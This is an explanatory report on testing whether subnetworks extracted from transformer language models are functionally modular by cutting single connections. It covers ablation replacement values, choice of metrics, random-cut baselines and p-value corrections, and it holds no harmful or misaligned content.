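# Cutting Single Connections to Test Whether Extracted Neural Subnetworks Are Functionally Modular

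## What is an extracted subnetwork, and what would make it modular?

An extracted subnetwork is a small part of a trained neural network that a search method picks out as responsible for one skill, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, extract such subnetworks to explain how a model performs a task. A network is functionally modular if its skills depend on separable subnetworks, so that removing one subnetwork does little harm to the other skills. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that some methods for editing models or making them safer assume this property. One way to test for it is to cut an extracted subnetwork's connections one at a time and measure how each cut changes performance on the subnetwork's own task and on other tasks.

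### Parts, connections and weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then runs a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research still uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 117 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

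*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the heads and MLP blocks pass results to one another through a shared running sum, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each head or block reads the current sum, computes a result from it and adds that result back in. After the last layer, a final step turns the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

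Writing the sum out term by term shows which parts can influence which. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, do this for a transformer with a single layer, two heads h₁ and h₂, and an MLP block f. If x is the embedding, then

output = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + f(x + h₁(x) + h₂(x)).

The output is a sum of four terms, so it has four incoming routes, one each from the embedding, the two heads and the MLP block. The MLP block has three incoming routes, from the embedding and the two heads, and each head has one, from the embedding, which makes nine routes in total. If a second layer is added, each of its heads reads the whole four-term sum and so has a route from the embedding, both first-layer heads and the first layer's MLP block. The same holds at any depth. A part in layer 12 receives what a part in layer 1 added just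 as directly as what a part in layer 11 added, because both are terms of the same sum. Heads within the same layer run in parallel, so there are no routes between them.

A computation graph represents a network's parts as nodes and the routes between them as connections, or edges. Researchers call an extracted subnetwork a circuit when it is a piece of this graph.

Cutting a connection differs from removing a weight or a part. The model doesn't store a connection as a single number; Elhage and colleagues obtain its effect by multiplying the output weights of the earlier part by the input weights of the later one. Setting one weight inside a head to zero slightly changes what the head computes, and every later part receives the altered result. Removing the head entirely means that no later part receives its output. Cutting only the connection from that head to, say, the MLP block in layer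 9 leaves the head working as before, and all its other recipients still get its output. The head may still affect that MLP block indirectly, through parts in the layers between.

The number of connections depends on how the researcher draws the graph. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) treats each head as a separate sender but gives all the heads in a layer one common input. This yields 2,041 connections in GPT-2 small (870 into attention layers, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output) and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, a newer model with about four billion weights. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small because it gives each of the 12 heads in a layer three inputs of its own: the query and the key, which together determine which positions the head copies from, and the value, which determines what it copies.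 This multiplies the 870 attention connections by 36 and leaves the rest unchanged. With heads split this way, CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million connections, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

What a study means by cutting "one connection" depends on how finely its graph is drawn. A single cut into an attention layer of the coarse graph corresponds to 36 cuts in the fine one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can draw still finer graphs, with nodes for individual neurons or a separate node for each token position.

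### How researchers extract a subnetwork

An extraction starts from a task with a measurable answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most studied one, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this measure and gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. They traced the behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

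Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC, which works backwards from the output, tries removing each connection, and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. On a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Trying every connection takes at least one run of the model for each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that this is practical for GPT-2 small but not for larger models, which have a million or so connections. Researchers have since developed two families of methods that need less computation.

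One family of methods scores every connection and keeps the highest scorers. The best-known example, edge attribution patching, compares an original prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the signals on the two prompts by the slope of the model's error with respect to the receiving part's input. The product estimates how much the error would grow if the corrupted signal replaced the original one. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run are enough to score every connection. Because the slope may be flat at the starting point even where a full replacement would change the output a lot, Hanna and colleagues average it over several points between the corrupted and the original prompt, a method called EAP-IG. Each score is in effect a prediction of how cutting that one connection will affect the task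 used for the extraction. If a later experiment makes the cut and performance on that task drops, the result confirms the prediction, but the scores contain no information about other tasks.

The other family learns an on/off mask. Bhaskar and colleagues attach an adjustable number between 0 (cut) and 1 (open) to each connection, without changing the model's weights. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, adjusts these numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. At the end, each number becomes 0 or 1. Because the numbers change together, the method can find connections that matter only in combination, which scoring each connection separately misses. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had earlier learned such masks over individual weights, reasoning that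 two functions can share a neuron but use different weights to compute with it. Yu and colleagues mask both weights and connections. They call the result a sheaf, a subnetwork that performs its task with everything else set to zero. Their IOI sheaf in GPT-2 small keeps 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the connections and still gets every answer right.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods across four tasks and several models and found that these two families located circuits better than the alternatives. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a newer method that trains its scores, outperforms the tested baselines of both kinds on the same benchmark. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two sheaves that both perform IOI perfectly and satisfy the usual criteria, although they overlap by only 4.1%. An extracted subnetwork is therefore one set of connections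 that can perform the task, and the model may contain others, even when the search method is better.

### Keeping, removing and cutting

Researchers test an extracted subnetwork by knockout. Depending on the test, they knock out connections, parts or weights, either by removing them while the network runs or by replacing them with another signal (zero, an average, or the signal from another prompt).

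For faithfulness, they knock out everything except the subnetwork and see how well it performs alone. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a performance score, N the full network, C the subnetwork and ∅ the network with everything knocked out. A value of 1 means that the subnetwork does as well as the whole, and 0 that it does no better than nothing at all. Wang and colleagues use a plainer measure, the gap between the two scores. Their 26 heads come within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance.

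To test completeness, the researcher reverses the experiment, knocking out the subnetwork, leaving everything else running and measuring how far performance on the task falls. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-2 small without its IOI sheaf picks the right name 49.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test is needed because networks can contain redundant parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical routes, either of which is enough for the task. One route alone is perfectly faithful, but the network can still do the task without it by using the other. They define completeness more strictly, requiring that for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the full network without K perform alike. The simpler test is the case where K is the whole circuit. Their IOI circuit passed when they chose subsets at random or by type of head, but a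 deliberate search found subsets for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09.

This report covers the third experiment, in which the researcher cuts one connection and leaves all the others in place, including the rest of the subnetwork. This takes far fewer trials than testing every combination of connections. Senthil Kumar counts 8,192 subsets for a circuit of 13 connections and 2⁴⁰⁰ for one of 400, while cutting each connection individually takes 13 and 400 trials.

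Faithfulness and completeness cannot establish modularity, because each is measured on only one task. Suppose a network has two skills, A and B, that both depend on every connection in a set S and on nothing else. A works when only S is kept and fails when S is removed, so S is faithful and complete for A. The same is true of B, so a researcher who started from B would also have extracted S and called it B's circuit, even though the two skills share all their connections. Li and Subramani likewise argue that a component may be critical to one task only because it is critical to every task, and they find that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks come close to this case.

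In a milder version, most of S might serve any task that involves reading a sentence, while a few of its connections serve A alone. This subnetwork can also pass both tests. Removing all of S would damage both A and B, hiding the few specialised connections. Cutting connections one by one could reveal them, but only if the researcher measures B as well as A.

### What modularity adds

Functional modularity is a claim about at least two skills. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) frame it causally, asking whether one computation can be disrupted while another is spared, and vice versa. The drop on a task is the intact network's performance minus its performance after a connection is knocked out. For two skills, A and B, modularity predicts that knocking out a connection from A's subnetwork will cause a clear drop on A (the own-task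 drop) and little or none on B (the off-task drop). It predicts the reverse for a connection from B's subnetwork. Both results together are a double dissociation, a standard Saha and colleagues borrow from neuroscience, where damage to one brain region impairs one function and damage to another region impairs a different one. If A and B instead depend on the same parts of the network, a cut should lower performance on both. If the network has redundant routes, a single cut may lower neither, which leaves open whether the subnetworks are modular.

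Csordás and colleagues obtained the predicted pattern by removing whole sets of weights. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input over repeated steps, to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. After they removed the weights that their mask had assigned to the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 2% and accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. When they removed the second sum's weights instead, accuracy on the second sum fell to 2% and accuracy on the first was 99%.

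The network in this example showed a double dissociation even though both tasks were addition, because it had learned the same operation twice, in separate weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore distinguish specialisation, which means using different modules for very different functions, from reuse, which means using the same module wherever the same function recurs. The networks they studied tended to specialise but not to reuse. The pattern of drops described above tests for specialisation, not reuse. If a network did reuse its modules, a cut at a step shared by two tasks would harm both, but this would not make the network less modular. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen before. A cut there might also harm a pattern-repetition task, so unrelated tasks such as arithmetic make a cleaner comparison.

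The verdict on modularity also depends on which units the researcher removes. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. The index rose to 0.47 when they instead removed directions in the network's activity, each a weighted mixture of many neurons. The two skills were therefore partly separable, although removing individual neurons had not shown it. A graph of heads and MLP blocks is likewise only one way to divide a transformer, and skills that no cut in that graph can separate may still be separable under another division.

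## How is a single connection removed?

To cut a connection, a researcher changes one term in the sum that a part of the network takes as input. The sending and receiving parts both keep running, but the receiver gets a different signal in place of the sender's output. The choice of replacement signal affects the result, as does whether the rest of the network stays connected during the cut.

### One term in a sum

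Senthil Kumar writes the operation as a gated sum. Every connection has a gate z, which is 1 when the connection is open and 0 when it is cut. A receiving part r then reads

x_r = Σ_w [z_w · a_w + (1 − z_w) · ã_w],

where the sum runs over all the earlier parts w that feed r. Here a_w is what w contributes on the original prompt and ã_w is the replacement value, in this case what w contributes on a corrupted prompt.

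Suppose that an MLP block has three senders, the embedding and two heads, and that each signal is a single number instead of a list of several hundred. On the original prompt the embedding contributes 2, the first head 5 and the second head −1, so the MLP block reads 6. On the corrupted prompt the three contributions are 2, 1 and 0. To cut the connection from the first head, the researcher sets its gate to 0 and leaves the other two at 1:

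x = (1·2 + 0·2) + (0·5 + 1·1) + (1·(−1) + 0·0) = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

The MLP block now computes its output from 2 rather than 6. Cutting the embedding's connection instead would change nothing, because the embedding contributes 2 on both prompts.

The researcher first runs the corrupted prompt and stores every part's output. During a second run on the original prompt, the program subtracts the sender's contribution from the receiver's input and adds the sender's stored contribution from the corrupted run. All later parts recompute their outputs from the inputs they now receive, and the researcher compares the final score with that of the intact model. The first head's other receivers still get its original 5. If the researcher removed the head itself, every sum that includes its output would contain 1 instead of 5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warn that removing a whole part changes many routes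 at once and can have unintended side effects (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024).

The term "knockout" goes back to the IOI paper, where Wang and colleagues used it for turning off a set of nodes while preserving all other computations. Their nodes were attention heads at particular token positions. For connections, they used a separate operation, path patching, which replaces a head's signal only on its way to chosen receivers. A patched path may pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads, so path patching covers both the direct connection and the indirect routes through any MLP blocks in between. Setting one gate to 0 is a narrower cut. Later researchers, including Yu and colleagues, apply "knockout" to connections as well.

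### What takes the place of the removed signal

A part's signal on a given prompt consists of its average over many prompts plus a deviation specific to this one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to separate two kinds of knockout: a zero removes both the average and the deviation, while a mean removes only the deviation. A signal from a corrupted prompt also keeps the average, but brings in that prompt's deviation. If the first head in the example contributes 3 on average, the same cut has three different results:

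| Replacement value | What the MLP block reads | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | loses its average and its deviation |
| Mean | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | loses its deviation |
| Corrupted prompt | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | has its deviation swapped for another prompt's |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but Wang and colleagues call it arbitrary. Later parts of the model may rely on the average value as a constant, and zeroing gave noisy results, so they used means instead. The choice of prompts to average over matters because every IOI prompt contains one name twice. An average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name has been repeated, which is a large part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged only within a sentence template, so that each position kept its grammatical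 role.

A corrupted prompt needs similar care. For IOI, Senthil Kumar keeps the first clause and replaces only the second mention of the repeated name, so that the sentence names three people and no longer favours one of the original two. For subject-verb agreement, the corrupted prompt switches the subject between singular and plural. When the task is to continue a repeated word pair, it changes the second word of the pair throughout. In each case the form stays the same and the correct answer changes. Researchers have also tried random noise. In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose optimal ablation, which Li and Subramani describe as using whichever constant keeps the model's error lowest.

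Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the common replacement values on a single scale. Let a be a signal on the original prompt and a′ the signal on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference Δ = a′ − a, a replacement value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The original signal has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's signal −1. In the example, where a = 5 and a′ = 1, zero has a dose of −1.5, so it overshoots the partner's signal. If the head had contributed 5 and 4, zero would have a dose of −9. Zeroing therefore disturbs the network most, relative to the contrast between the two prompts, when that contrast is small. The scale fits single numbers, such as the activity of the individual neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied. A connection carries a list of numbers, and zero may not lie on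 the line between its two values, but inserting the same value every time still does different amounts of damage.

### The dispute over zeroing

Yu and colleagues reject the common preference for means and corrupted prompts, and DiscoGP, the method that finds their sheaves, builds zeroing into training. It turns the adjustable number l attached to each weight and connection into a score

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ),

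where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply the scores separate. The method keeps a weight or connection if its score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise multiplies it by zero. The randomness makes the search try many combinations. Gradient descent then adjusts all the l values together to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse.

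The first term is large when the subnetwork gives a low probability to the full model's answer. The second is large when the network without the subnetwork does anything other than guess evenly among the possible answers. The third grows with the share of weights and connections kept. The two λs set how much the second and third terms count.

GPT-2 small can only guess on IOI without its sheaf, but the second term trained the search to produce this completeness result. The search could have achieved it partly by including connections that every task needs, since removing those also ruins performance on IOI. The result therefore gives no reason to expect the sheaf to be specific to IOI.

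Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the sheaf paper, that other replacement values are too lenient. They compared the signals on each connection before and after replacement using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. On IOI, the average similarity to the original signal was 0.943 for means and 0.996 for corrupted prompts, compared with 0.597 for a completely different sentence. They concluded that a connection "knocked out" in this way may still pass on a lot of information about the task. They also tested a circuit that ACDC had found using corrupted prompts. With everything outside it set to zero, the circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

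The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they look. The corrupted prompt in this comparison, "When Mary and John went to the store, Katie gave a drink to", differs from the original in only one name, so most of what the network computes about the two sentences should be the same, including their grammar and the fact that a name comes next. Even a completely different sentence gives 0.597, so the signals have much in common whatever the prompt. A small but decisive difference hardly affects cosine similarity. For example, if only the second number concerns the task, the signals (10, 1) and (10, −1) carry opposite task information but have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. If the shared part were about 22 times as large as the task part, a complete reversal would still give 0.996.

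Corrupted signals do not preserve the answer. When every gate in the sum is 0, each part of the network receives exactly what it would on the corrupted prompt, so the network responds to that prompt. When Senthil Kumar closed every connection in a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, the model chose the right name in 48.5% of IOI cases, no better than guessing.

Yu and colleagues are right, however, that replaced signals keep whatever the two prompts share. The corrupted IOI sentence still mentions Mary and John, so a connection that carries the available names to later parts of the network would have nearly the same signal as before. Cutting it might not lower performance, even though the task requires that information. The ACDC result fits this explanation, since ACDC's search used corrupted prompts and so did not favor keeping connections whose signals are the same on both. When Yu and colleagues instead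 learned a mask over connections while zeroing the rest, they found an IOI subnetwork that answered every case correctly with 2.97% of the connections. They also list 51.6% accuracy for ACDC under mean replacement, but this may be a copying error, because the entry repeats the accuracy and size from the zeroing test and its other two scores match those for a grammar task. If the figure is correct, it would suggest that zeroing did not cause the circuit's failure.

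Critics object that zeroing a connection gives the network inputs it never receives in normal use, so performance may drop because the input is unusual rather than because the connection matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers evidence for this objection. In models with 410 million or more parameters, zeroing the connections outside a circuit left at most 0.5% accuracy, while zeroing whole senders left 35–90%. The connection-level test zeroed between 71% and 95% of all connections. Yu and colleagues respond that poor scores under zeroing reveal incomplete circuits, not a flaw in the test.

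Zeroing isn't always the stricter test, either. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test that kept only a circuit's components and replaced everything else. In that test, 33% of the model's predictions survived when the replacement was zero, but only 3% when it came from a different input. Zeroing also removes the parts of the network that lower the predicted word's score, which can leave that score higher than in the intact model. The IOI circuit contains such parts, which Wang and colleagues call negative name mover heads.

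### How much the choice changes the results

Miller and colleagues were early to measure how the removal method changes a circuit's score, using the original IOI circuit. That circuit originally scored 87% when everything outside it was replaced with means. The score rose substantially when they cut connections instead of removing heads. It fell when they used values from corrupted prompts instead of means, and when they stopped distinguishing between token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit rated the wrong name above the correct one.

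Miller and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. A corrupted prompt therefore supplies the same signal, and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zero destroys it, and the program fails. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted prompts both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. They conclude that choosing the replacement value is part of defining the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the step that decides a name should come next should use zeros, and one who takes that step for granted should use means.

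Newer work has the same problem. Senthil Kumar extracted circuits with corrupted prompts and then tested some with means. One task was to complete a Python function's documentation with the right argument name. On this task, a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The circuits whose scores held up when the rule changed generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that the choice of rule matters more when more connections are cut.

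The choice seems to matter less when researchers remove only a few parts and leave everything else running:

- Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, removed the 0.1% of neurons most important to a task and got similar results with all three replacement values.
- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) concerns models that see sums whose answers are one too high and learn to add the extra one. After the removal of a small set of heads, the models gave only ordinary sums, again with all three kinds of replacement.
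- For single weights, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference between zero and the average weight, because the average was tiny compared with the weights removed.

There are exceptions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for the backup heads in the IOI circuit, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the versions of mean replacement that were feasible to run often hardly distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zeros.

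The result of a single cut in an otherwise intact network should therefore depend less on the replacement value than the result of a faithfulness test, which replaces nearly everything. In the coarse graph of GPT-2 small, the final output has 157 incoming connections, so cutting one changes only one of its input terms. None of these studies tests this directly for single connections, so it is sensible to run each cut with at least two replacement values.

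The precaution matters more when the question is whether a subnetwork is specific to its task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested whether circuits did better on the range of inputs they came from than on other ranges. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuits had a small advantage on their own range, which was statistically significant in every model. With means, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared. The researchers concluded that the replacement signals had caused the advantage, not specialisation.

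Each replacement value can distort a comparison between tasks. Replacing a signal with zero removes its constant part as well as its varying part. Other tasks may need the constant part, so performance on an unrelated task can fall even if the varying part serves only one skill. Using a value from a corrupted prompt avoids this problem, but each task needs its own corrupted prompts. If a researcher measures arithmetic while inserting signals from IOI sentences, the model may fail because those signals don't fit an arithmetic prompt.

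### Cutting in the subnetwork or in the full network

A researcher can cut a connection in the isolated subnetwork, with everything outside it knocked out, or in the full network. The two methods can give opposite results. Take the earlier example of a network with two identical routes, P and Q, and suppose that each delivers 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The answer is right whenever the total is at least 1, and the extracted subnetwork contains only P.

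| | P open | P cut |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated subnetwork (Q closed) | 1 + 0 = 1, right | 0 + 0 = 0, wrong |
| Full network (Q open) | 1 + 1 = 2, right | 0 + 1 = 1, right |

The cut destroys the skill in the isolated subnetwork but doesn't change the answer in the full network. Both results are correct, because only the subnetwork depends on P. Wang and colleagues' strict completeness criterion would flag this case.

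The reverse can happen when the full network contains a route that works against the answer. Suppose P and Q each deliver 1, a third route N delivers −1, and the answer is right if the total is above 0. The extracted subnetwork consists of P and Q, with N closed and contributing 0. Cutting P in the extracted subnetwork lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the answer is still right. In the full network, the same cut lowers the total from 1 to 0 and makes the answer wrong.

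Real models have counterparts to both toy networks. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been removed. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of this apparent self-repair. They found parts of the intact model that oppose the answer in proportion to the strength of an earlier signal. When a knockout weakens that signal, the opposition also weakens, which offsets some of the loss. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, seven scaled with the signal in this way, and all seven opposed the answer. On either account, a connection may contribute a lot in the intact network even if removing it causes only a small drop. The drop would be larger in an isolated subnetwork that leaves out the backup heads and the opposing parts.

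Isolation also has drawbacks. It replaces nearly every other signal in the network, so the result of a single cut is as sensitive to the choice of replacement values as a faithfulness test is. It also makes it impossible, in most cases, to compare the cut's effect across tasks. A subnetwork extracted for IOI has usually lost the connections that arithmetic needs, so its arithmetic score may be close to zero before the cut and have little room to fall. One solution is to merge the subnetworks of two tasks, as Yu and colleagues did with their sheaves, and make the cut in the combined network. Otherwise, off-task drops have to be measured in the full network, where backups and counterweights can hide part of the damage.

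## How large must a drop be, and compared with what?

Cutting almost any connection changes a model's output a little, so a drop in score on its own is weak evidence that the connection matters. The drop's size depends on how the researcher scores the model, and its importance depends on how much other cuts lower the same score.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. The logit difference is a finer measure, because it tracks how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes every possible next token into account. If p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability after the cut, then

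KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) · ln(p(t)/q(t)).

The result is 0 when the cut changes no probability, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Each measure can miss an effect that another picks up. Suppose that a model chooses among only three words, "Mary" (the right answer), "John" and "the", and that three different cuts change its logits as follows:

| Effect of the cut | Logits of Mary, John, the | Top word | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | KL divergence |
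|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 5, 2, 1 | Mary | 3 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Weakens "Mary" | 3, 2, 1 | Mary | 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Promotes "the" | 5, 2, 6 | the | 3 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| Strengthens "Mary" | 7, 2, 1 | Mary | 5 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The cut that weakens "Mary" removes two-thirds of the logit difference, but accuracy stays the same because "Mary" still comes first. The cut that promotes "the" makes the model answer wrongly, but the logit difference between the two names doesn't change. An accuracy score based only on whether "Mary" ranks above "John" wouldn't reflect this error either. The cut that strengthens "Mary" improves performance, but KL divergence still rises because it measures any change in the model's output, good or bad.

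Probability also has drawbacks as a measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that using probability can also miss parts of the model that work against the answer. The last row of the table suggests why. The logit difference rises from 3 to 5, but the probability has little room to rise because it is already near its maximum.

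The measure can change which parts of a real model look important. Zhang and Nanda replaced the signals of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, while the model recalled facts. Their ratio for how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of a fact's subject was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. The choice of measure mattered less in *Weight Patching* (2026), where KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal signals picked out nearly the same heads and neurons.

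*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for using logit difference rather than the share of answers that an intervention flips. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy can help confirm a hypothesis, since whether the model answers correctly is in some sense what matters. Cutting a single connection usually has a small effect, so logit difference is the more useful main measure here. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary and KL divergence can then detect changes that involve neither of the two names.

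### Fresh prompts, compared one by one

An extraction method keeps the connections that scored highest on the extraction prompts. Some of them scored highly by luck, so measuring the drop on the same prompts would overstate it. Li and Subramani therefore extract each circuit from 1,000 prompts and measure accuracy on 200 others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* splits each set of 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for extraction, 225 for choosing how strictly to prune, and 225 for the final test.

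The intact and cut models should answer the same test prompts, so that the researcher can see which answers changed. Suppose accuracy on 200 prompts falls from 90% to 85%. If each model had answered a different set of 200 prompts, the difference would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. If both models answered the same prompts, the drop could mean that the cut turned ten right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Chance would then be a poor explanation, because ten random changes would all go the same way only 2 times in 1,024. The same drop could also mean that the cut turned 20 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 10% of the time.

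A paired comparison can show that the cut changed the model's performance. However, with enough prompts it will detect even a trivial change, and it doesn't show whether a cut somewhere else would have had the same effect.

### Random cuts as a yardstick

Any cut may do some harm, simply because later parts then have to work with an altered input. Researchers estimate this general harm by cutting randomly chosen connections. Where they draw those connections from determines which question the comparison answers:

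| Source of the random connections | Question |
|---|---|
| The network outside the subnetwork | Does the tested connection matter more than those the search left out? |
| The subnetwork itself | Does it stand out among the connections the search kept? |
| Connections of the same type, in similar layers | Does it matter more than its place in the network would suggest? |
| Connections whose signals change by a similar amount | Does it matter more than an equally large disturbance elsewhere? |

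Connections drawn at random from outside the subnetwork, without matching, are a weak baseline because most connections contribute little to any given task. A random sample of 200 connections from the fine graph of GPT-2 small would contain, on average, 0.4 of the 68 that ACDC kept for completing a span of years. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly compares random sets of connections with sets chosen by the search. Adding random connections to an incomplete circuit raised accuracy by 0.010 to 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding the same number chosen by the search raised it by 0.12 to 0.76.

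Matching controls to the tested connection by type and layer makes the comparison fairer. In the coarse graph of GPT-2 small, only 8% of connections lead to the final output. These connections affect the logits directly, while a random sample would consist mostly of connections into attention layers and MLP blocks. If the tested connection runs from a head in layer 9 to the final output, its controls should also run from heads in nearby layers to the final output.

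Controls can also be matched by signal size, so that their signals change between the original and corrupted prompts by about as much as the tested connection's. This excludes connections whose signals don't change, which are useless as controls because cutting them does nothing. But matching may also remove part of the effect under study, since a connection that carries the answer may change a lot between prompts precisely because the answer changes. It is safer to report the result with and without matching.

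Controls from inside the subnetwork can also mislead. If every connection in the subnetwork is vital, none will stand out from the others, even though cutting any one of them causes a large drop in performance.

Li and Subramani use a matched control for sets of whole parts. They remove a task's circuit S, which consists of attention heads and MLP blocks or, in separate experiments, of individual neurons. They then restore it and remove a random set R from the rest of the network, with the same number of parts of each type. The loss from removing R estimates what the model loses when that much of its capacity disappears. Li and Subramani define

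necessity = (acc(R) − acc(S)) / acc(∅),

where acc(S) is the accuracy after removing S, and acc(∅) is that of the intact model. If the intact model scores 90%, and removing R leaves 75% while removing S leaves 30%, necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. The formula attributes 15 of the 60 lost points to reduced capacity and 45 to the circuit in particular.

To adapt the formula to a single connection, a researcher can replace S with that connection and acc(R) with the average over many matched single cuts. Suitable controls are also easier to find for single connections than for whole circuits. If a circuit contains more than half of a model's MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to form a matched set. This could be a problem for some of Li and Subramani's circuits, which consist almost entirely of MLP blocks.

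### From a ranking to a p-value

Suppose that a researcher cuts one connection, makes 200 matched random cuts, and finds that 4 of the random cuts do at least as much harm. If the tested connection is no different from the controls, its drop is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it lands among the five most harmful is

p = (4 + 1)/(200 + 1) = 5/201 ≈ 0.025.

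A p-value of 5/201 ≈ 0.025 is below the customary limit of 0.05. But if the researcher tests 50 connections and none of them is special, about 50 × 5/201 ≈ 1.2 will have a p-value this low by chance. The limit must therefore be stricter when more connections are tested.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. With 200 random cuts as controls, no connection can meet this limit, because even if cutting it does more harm than every control, p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Meeting the limit would require at least 999 random cuts.

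*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the connections it accepts. The method sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 · k/50, where k is its place in the order, and accepts every connection up to that point. If five connections each do more harm than any of the 200 controls, they pass, because 1/201 is just below 0.05 · 5/50 = 0.005. If only one does, and the other 49 have unremarkable p-values, that connection fails.

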